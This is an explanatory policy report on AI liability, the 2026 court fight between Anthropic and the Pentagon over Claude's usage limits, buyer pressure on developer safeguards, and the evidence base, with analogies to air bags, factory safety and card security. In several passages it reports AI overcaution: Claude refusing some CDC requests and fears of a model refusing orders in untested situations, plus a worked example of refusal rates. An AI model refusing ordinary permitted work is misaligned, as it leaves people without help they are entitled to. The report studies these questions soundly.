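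Making deployers liable for an AI system's errors is useful only if they can do something about them. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) study who should pay when an AI system makes things up. They find that liability for the deployer, the organisation operating the system, can be desirable only if it leads the deployer to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops. Human reviewers often miss mistakes, so a hospital that pays for every error may buy more insurance without catching many more errors.

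Liability works least well for catastrophes. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a developer worth $50 billion would lose no more in a $500 billion disaster than in a $50 billion one. Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes that liability after the event is inadequate on its own for the developers of the most capable models, and in some respects perverse, especially since society relies on those developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants a government body or neutral experts to have the power to check the developers' work before anyone is harmed.

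## When do buyers weaken a developer's safeguards?

Liability affects a developer's safeguards indirectly, by changing what a failure would cost. A large customer can directly ask the developer to remove a safeguard, and refuse to buy if it won't. Such pressure can go much further, as it did in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War).

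### What the Pentagon demanded

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin gives the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could choose and attack a target without a person deciding. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

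That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential.

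Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude, which the military relied on heavily to choose targets in Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

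### The case for each side

A commander needs to know before an operation that the equipment will work. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles and to refuse some tasks, so Claude might refuse an order in a situation that nobody tested. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Government lawyers also argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026).

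The government also argues that public authorities, not a company, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

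Anthropic told the Pentagon that, based on Claude's training and testing, it did not believe Claude could safely carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. A developer often knows more than its customer about how its model fails. If the maker of a triage tool had never tested it on children, a hospital would probably want the maker to rule out using it on them.

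Anthropic argues that existing legal limits on surveillance aren't enough, because lawmakers didn't write them with AI in mind. An agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people but have too few analysts to combine them. With AI, it could build a detailed picture of each person's life without breaking any law. Anthropic considers such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

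Both sides' arguments rely on the fact that nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do. The government fears that Claude will refuse when soldiers need it, and Anthropic fears that Claude will attack when it shouldn't. Deleting the two limits from the contract wouldn't have made Claude more predictable, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The government's concern about reliability is therefore a better reason to test Claude thoroughly, or choose another model, than to remove the limits.

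The argument about authority is stronger. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would rarely have stopped it from doing anything. But the two sides could still have disagreed about what the limits covered. Suppose software chooses a target and an officer has ten seconds to object. The Pentagon might say a person is in control, and Anthropic might call the system an autonomous weapon. The government did not want a supplier to have a say in settling that question.

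### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under one of the laws must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
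| What they might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No | Yes |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation and the wider bans | The judges upheld the designation by 2 to 1 |

Lin decided that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in the military law, because she read the law as aimed at hidden sabotage and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Three days after Hegseth announced his decision, Michael wrote a four-page memo giving the government's reasons. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't dispute, that it can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

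The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try to do this, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

Lin also concluded that national security was a pretext. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating its right to free speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting.

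The wider bans were even harder to defend. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. They had told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, but Hegseth never withdrew his announcement. But Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

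The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a broader law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, points out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad.

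CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains why the majority found that the law covered this conduct. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive, so Anthropic did not need to have had bad intentions. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable. That reading could affect other developers too, since most also build refusals into their models or restrict how customers may use them.

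The different wording of the two laws explains only part of the disagreement. The courts also differed over the government's motive, although they were considering the same events. Lin relied heavily on officials' public statements about Anthropic. The appeals court deferred more to the Pentagon's judgement about national security.

The facts in Lin's order weaken the majority's concern about refusals. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security work. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation abroad, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

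Both laws also require the government to consider milder measures first. The obvious one was to stop buying Claude. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that a government lawyer told the appeals court the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. That claim is hard to reconcile with letting Anthropic's products stay in military systems for up to six more months.

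### What has happened since

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest a different purpose (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

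The September ruling leaves Claude barred from Pentagon contracts, while Lin's order lets civilian agencies keep buying it. When Lin ruled, Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal. Officials have continued to work with Anthropic. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using the company's Mythos model.

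Anthropic was still refusing to drop the two limits when the case reached the appeals court, but resisting the pressure was expensive. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but Lin temporarily blocked them in March, before anyone could see their full effect.

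### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Hegseth's January order requires the same "any lawful use" term in all those suppliers' contracts.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. It said the contract allowed all lawful purposes, but that it would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce this partly through its own safety software and staff with security clearance. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called these protections "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business his company had lost, so his view isn't neutral.

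OpenAI's agreement suggests that a developer can accept the Pentagon's wording and still try to keep some limits. How much protection those limits give depends on what happens when they conflict with the wording. A contract that prohibits only unlawful surveillance adds little to the law. If OpenAI's contract also prohibits some lawful surveillance, the Pentagon has accepted the kind of limit it refused to accept from Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell which is true without the full contract.

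### Quieter ways to get fewer limits

Most customers can't threaten a developer as the Pentagon did, but they may be able to negotiate special terms in private. The Pentagon had done this before the dispute. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes interrupt it. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

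Special terms can be justified, since someone at a public health agency may have good reason to ask questions about a dangerous virus that would look alarming coming from a stranger. After Claude refused some of the CDC's requests, Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. Once a developer has checked who a customer is, it can relax a filter for that customer alone. But the customer then has to watch for misuse by its own staff, because the developer may no longer be able to.

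Other buyers choose a model that refuses less, which is also often reasonable. For example, a triage tool that won't read a note because it mentions an overdose could delay urgent treatment. A developer can win such buyers by training its model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, but it is easier to make the model refuse less of everything.

A buyer can easily mistake a weaker safeguard for a more accurate one. Suppose a hospital uses a model that refuses 50 of 1,000 harmless requests and 90 of 100 harmful ones. The developer offers two updates that each refuse only 10 of the harmless requests, but the first still refuses 90 of the harmful ones and the second refuses 60. If the hospital counts only the refusals its staff complain about, it will rate the updates equally, although the second lets through four times as many harmful requests. Buyers who ask for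 fewer refusals should test both kinds of request or ask the developer for both figures.

Buyers can also switch to a supplier with fewer limits. Suppliers differ in what they allow; when Reuters reporters asked four chatbots for sexualised images, only Grok complied. When a customer switches, the lost sale gives the first developer a reason to relax its safeguards, though the switch doesn't weaken them directly. The partner that replaced Claude isn't an example of this, because it was responding to the government's bans, not looking for a more permissive model. Adapting a model can also weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident, which is one reason researchers have proposed rules for those who adapt models.

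It is hard to tell how often any of this happens. Developers and large customers usually keep their terms confidential, and some details about Claude Gov come from evidence in a lawsuit. Developers don't have to announce that they loosened a filter after a complaint, and customers can switch developers without explaining why. Developers could make this easier to study by publishing how many customers have special terms and which safeguards those terms relax, without naming them.

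### When customers want stronger safeguards

Customers sometimes push developers to strengthen safeguards instead. In March 2023, after complaints from businesses and programmers who paid to build on its models, OpenAI stopped training on the data they sent unless they agreed. That August, customers of the video call company Zoom objected to terms that seemed to let it train AI on their calls, and Zoom changed the terms within days. In its contract clause, GSA also asks suppliers for stronger protection of the government's data.

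In each of these cases, customers wanted protection for themselves, whereas the Pentagon wanted to remove limits that mainly protected other people. Buyers have an obvious reason to ask for safeguards they would suffer without, but less reason to keep ones that get in their way and protect someone else. A hospital, for example, will probably insist that its supplier keep patients' records private, because a leak could lead to fines and lawsuits. It is unlikely to ask whether the model inside its triage tool could help someone attack a bank.

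The Pentagon disputed a developer's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It has its own reasons to be careful with autonomous weapons, since an unreliable one could kill American soldiers as well as civilians. But mass surveillance mostly harms people who have no part in the contract. They can't bargain with either side and may never learn about it, so they depend more on the developer's limit or on the law.

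But a request for fewer limits is sometimes justified, as the CDC's experience shows. A developer can ask whether the customer has a legitimate need and whether someone will still protect the people the safeguard was meant to protect. It also needs to be able to refuse. If it refuses an ordinary buyer, the buyer can go elsewhere and the developer loses one contract.

Lin distinguished between the government's power as a customer, which lets it end a contract, and its power as a sovereign, which it used when it tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers. If a government can use both to win a dispute over contract terms, a developer might give up a safeguard to protect the rest of its business, even if it could afford to lose the government's contract.

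## How good is the evidence, and what is missing?

The evidence on what buyers, regulators and affected people achieve is uneven. It comes in six main kinds.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of recommendations | The MIT mapping of mitigations | What governments and researchers propose | Whether the proposals work |
| Expert opinion | The Delphi survey on AI risks | What informed people expect | Whether they are right |
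| Compliance counts | New York's missing hiring audits | How many organisations visibly carry out a duty | Whether the duty reduces harm |
| Before-and-after cases | ChatGPT's changes after Italy's emergency order | That a change followed an action | What would have happened anyway |
| Controlled studies | The hiring and lending experiment in Italy and Germany | What one factor caused in one setting | Whether the result holds elsewhere |
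| Theory | The model of weak rules that backfire | What follows from stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |

Controlled studies usually give the best evidence of cause and effect, but weaker evidence is sometimes enough. When Michigan stopped letting its computer find people guilty of fraud on its own, it was clear without an experiment that the computer's unreviewed findings would stop. Experiments are more useful for measures that may have little effect, such as human review.

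For buyers, the evidence is stronger about the problem than about the remedy. Tests at several health systems showed clearly that a sepsis tool's accuracy varies between hospitals, but there doesn't seem to be a study of whether hospitals that test their tools, or negotiate better contracts, harm fewer patients. For regulators and affected people, most of the evidence comes from before-and-after cases, and people seldom write about cases where nothing changed.

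### Gaps that researchers acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues state that their mapping of mitigations doesn't assess how effective the measures are, what they cost or how they affect one another. A small hospital that can afford only one measure therefore can't use the mapping to choose between testing its triage tool and hiring an interpreter. Only seven of the 13 documents in the mapping explicitly link their measures to particular risks, so researchers studying measures from the other six don't know which harm to count.

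The *International AI Safety Report* has similar gaps. Bengio and colleagues want more research on how well mitigations work in practice for different communities and organisations, including small and medium-sized companies. They also found too little evidence on how to get different organisations to adopt mitigations, and on how risks differ between regions, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The 2026 report deliberately concentrates on risks from the most capable models, so it leaves out some subjects that the 2025 edition covered, including bias and privacy, which are among the risks that buyers and affected people can do most about.

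### Why is it so hard to measure?

Nobody counts how many AI systems are in use. Suppose a regulator receives 20 reports about triage tools one year and 40 the next. Reports per hospital doubled if 1,000 hospitals used the tools in both years, but fell by half if the number of hospitals rose from 1,000 to 4,000. A regulator that doesn't know how many hospitals use the tools can't tell which happened.

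Private contracts also make it hard to find out whether a right to test prevents harm. A researcher would compare buyers that have the right with buyers that don't, but outsiders rarely know which buyers have it.

Reported incidents are a biased sample, because reports tend to come from careful organisations and confident people. A hospital may have no reports because its AI tool is excellent or because its staff don't notice the tool's mistakes.

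Several measures also often take effect at the same time. This happened in the Grok case, and we can't separate their effects because there is no similar case to compare it with.

Finally, AI systems change faster than researchers can finish studies. For example, developers had released better models before the results of the biology trial with novices came out. Studies of a rule or a contract term should stay useful longer than studies of a model. A finding that suppliers ignore a duty to report changes could still be true after they replace every model they sell.

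### Air bags in government cars

Some comparable measures in other industries are better documented. Long before GSA wrote an AI clause, it used its buying power to promote air bags. In the mid-1980s, it and the road safety agency NHTSA bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with an air bag for the driver. In a speech, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985), then transportation secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped the purchase would produce crash data, encourage manufacturers to sell air bags to the public, and persuade private companies to buy them for their fleets.

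GAO, Congress's audit office, had already predicted in *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) that the project would give no statistically significant evidence on injuries or deaths. But it expected the project to show whether manufacturers could produce air bags, whether the bags were reliable and whether drivers would accept them. GAO put the extra cost at about $1,050 per car, or $5.25 million for 5,000 cars.

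*Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) reports 167 crashes in which the air bags inflated. Its figures also cover cars bought later and 539 converted police cars. No driver in those 167 crashes had severe or critical injuries, and 14 had moderate to serious ones. Two other air bags inflated in parked, empty cars, and both designs changed as a result. One driver died when a Tempo hit a heavy truck so hard that the crash destroyed the electrical system before the air bag could inflate.

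Roberts records the injuries of 162 drivers whose air bags inflated. Even with no severe injuries among 162 people, the true rate of severe injury could be as high as about 2%. Roberts also doesn't compare these crashes with similar ones in cars without air bags, so the count can't show how many injuries the bags prevented. The count is better evidence that the bags were reliable, which critics had doubted.

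The effect on the market is harder to judge. The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Bag Numbers Balloon As Rules Tighten* reports sales of 400,000 cars with air bags in the 1988 model year and 700,000 in 1989, and manufacturers expected 2.9 million in 1990. But a federal rule was phasing in air bags or automatic seat belts from the 1987 model year and would cover every new car by 1990. The rule probably explains much of the increase. It doesn't fully explain why manufacturers chose air bags over automatic belts, and the government's good experience with air bags may have contributed to that choice.

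A large buyer of AI could likewise pay for a safeguard that suppliers don't yet offer, then publish how reliably it works. It would have more trouble measuring the results than a buyer of air bags did. An air bag stays the same for the life of the car, and investigators can find and count the crashes. A supplier can change an AI model without warning, and a patient whom a triage tool ranked too low may look like any other patient who got worse. Air bags also protected the buyer's own employees, whereas many AI safeguards protect strangers.

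### Factory safety in Bangladesh

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 garment workers. Foreign clothing companies then set up two schemes to make their suppliers' factories safer. One, the Accord, was a legally binding agreement between brands and trade unions. The other, the Alliance, included Walmart, Costco and Target.

Researchers have found it hard to isolate the Accord's effect. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) concludes that working conditions improved after the disaster. Women's wages rose at first but later fell by an estimated 20%. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the response to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017.

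Both studies use a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of comparable cases, to estimate what would have happened without the disaster. But they measure the effect of the whole response, which also included a higher minimum wage and less use of small subcontractors. A VoxEU article on the first study adds that a minimum wage can affect pay at once, while safety requirements take longer. An evaluation in the first year could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about wages.

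Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* reports a cleaner test, conducted with the Alliance's 29 buyers and 84 factories that employed nearly 92,000 people. Bangladeshi law required each factory to have a safety committee of workers and managers. The buyers began enforcing this law at a randomly chosen half of the factories and waited until later to enforce it at the rest. Enforcement consisted of a little training and six months of reports, calls and visits.

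Compliance improved, and safety rose by 0.16 standard deviations on an index that included an independent checklist. A standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ, so this is a small gain. In the 62 factories with clinic records, the share of workers who sought medical care fell by 15% to 16%. But the factories' official registers showed slightly more injuries, mainly minor ones. Boudreau's explanation is that stronger committees made people more willing to report them.

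The committees would have seemed to make factories more dangerous if judged by reported injuries. AI incident counts could mislead in the same way. If a hospital encourages nurses to report the triage tool's mistakes, reported incidents may rise even as the tool improves.

The experiment was too small to measure deaths, and after nine or ten months the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant, though the improvement in compliance lasted. Well-managed factories made most of the gains, and badly managed ones did not improve. If AI suppliers respond in the same way, a contract clause may have the least effect on badly managed suppliers, which need it most.

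Penalties also seem to matter. Boudreau cites research finding that a failing audit grade improved compliance among the clothing company Gap's suppliers if Gap also threatened to cut their orders. Hospitals that buy together could make that threat to an adapter, because there are usually other adapters to choose from. Threatening the developer of the underlying model would be harder, because only a few companies make the leading models.

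### Security rules for payment cards

Shops that accept cards must follow a security standard called PCI DSS, which the card companies wrote and each shop's bank enforces by contract. This resembles an AI buyer's attempt to pass duties along a supply chain. Compliance with PCI DSS has been poor. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, report that 32.4% of organisations complied fully in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023, when many were preparing for a new version of the standard. These figures come from Verizon, a telecoms company that assesses organisations against the standard. Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) put full compliance at 27.9%, down from about 55% in 2016.

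Organisations that comply fully seem to have fewer thefts of card data. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) reports that the company investigated nearly 300 breaches from 2010 to 2016 and found that none of the organisations was fully compliant at the time. If half of all organisations had complied throughout and compliance made no difference, about 150 of the 300 would have been compliant. But investigators who know that thieves got in will look harder for a missing control than an assessor on a routine visit. Verizon also sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

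Park and Hastings blame weak enforcement and compare PCI DSS with laws on health data and privacy that carry larger penalties, but the comparison doesn't support their claim well. They had no compliance rate for the US health privacy law, so they calculated a "success rate" of 92% from the small number of organisations that regulators had penalised. By that method, a regulator that never penalised anyone would have a success rate of 100%. They are more convincing about conflicts of interest. A bank that punishes a shop may lose it as a customer, just as an auditor may lose a client by failing an AI supplier.

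From October 2015, the card companies also made US shops without a chip reader liable for fraud that a reader could have prevented. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, found that chip payments rose from less than 5% of in-person debit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. But on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud was about the same in 2021 (9.1 cents per $100 of in-person debit payments) as in 2015 (9.0 cents). Criminals could still copy the magnetic stripe, damage the chip on the fake card and get the terminal to read the stripe instead. The rate fell to 8.0 cents in 2023, according to Hayashi's 2026 update.

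The rule shifted losses to shops on these networks, which by 2021 were losing more to in-person fraud than the banks that issued the cards. Cardholders' losses also rose, for reasons Hayashi couldn't identify. Fraud might have grown faster without chips, so the rule may have worked better than these figures suggest. Still, they show that harm doesn't always fall when nearly everyone adopts a safeguard.

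Online fraud shows how simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. According to another Kansas City Fed briefing, online fraud on the smaller debit networks rose from 2.1 to 8.5 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, just before the new rule, and by less than 3 cents in the next two years. Someone who looked only at the years after 2015 might have blamed the rule for pushing criminals online, but the rise had begun earlier and was slowing.

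Several companies share responsibility for an AI product, as they do for a card payment, and the company that could prevent a harm may not be the one that pays for it. Researchers can calculate card fraud per dollar because card networks record every payment, but there is no such record of decisions made with AI.

### Studies that would help

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof. A buyer or regulator can partly avoid this by introducing a measure in stages and comparing those who get it first with those who get it later.

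A group of hospitals could test the effect of a contract clause by phasing it in. Suppose the clause requires their 80 AI suppliers to give notice of model changes and allow tests of each new version. The hospitals could apply it to 40 suppliers, chosen at random, in January and to the others a year later. At the end of the first year, outside researchers would run the same secret test cases on every product and compare the share that fail in each group. Fault reports would be a poor measure, because the clause itself should produce more of them.

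If 30% of products failed without the clause and 10% with it, a study of this size would detect the difference more often than not. It would usually miss a fall from 30% to 20%. The group should assign the clause to a random half of the suppliers rather than of the hospitals, because a supplier that fixes a fault for one hospital will probably fix it for all of them. But suppliers in both halves might use the same developer's model, and an improvement to that model would make the clause look less effective than it was. GSA has more suppliers than any group of hospitals and could run a larger study when it adds its clause to existing contracts.

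**Random audits of deployers.** A city could pick 400 large employers at random, warn half of them that inspectors will come at the end of the year, and then inspect all 400 to find the share that use a hiring tool without the audit the law requires. If 60 of the 200 unwarned employers had broken the law, the rate among all the city's large employers would probably be between 24% and 37%. New York has no such estimate. Comparing the two halves would also show how much expecting an inspection changes employers' behaviour.

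Inspectors would need the legal power to see how recruiters use each tool's scores. They could also test the tools with matched, fictional applications, because a tool can be unfair even when the employer has a valid audit.

To test whether complaints lead developers to fix their models, researchers could collect 100 minor faults in widely used models, report 50 of them at random and hold back the rest for three months. They would test for all 100 every week. If 30 of the reported faults and 20 of the others disappeared, reporting would account for about 10 of the 30 repairs. Someone who tracked only the reported faults would attribute all 30 to reporting. The researchers should also reword each test to check that the developer has fixed the fault and not just blocked one phrase.

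Similar weekly tests could show whether developers weaken safeguards when customers complain about refusals. Researchers would need to know when customers complained, and would have to test harmful requests as well as harmless ones. They couldn't ethically withhold a report of a fault that might injure someone, so the experiment would reveal little about how developers handle the most serious reports.

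None of these studies could measure whether catastrophes became less frequent, because catastrophes are too rare to compare between groups and nobody should wait for one. Researchers can instead test individual safeguards, for example by counting how many disguised orders for dangerous DNA a supplier accepts before and after it has to be certified. That would show how well the screening catches the disguises the researchers thought of, but an attacker might think of others.
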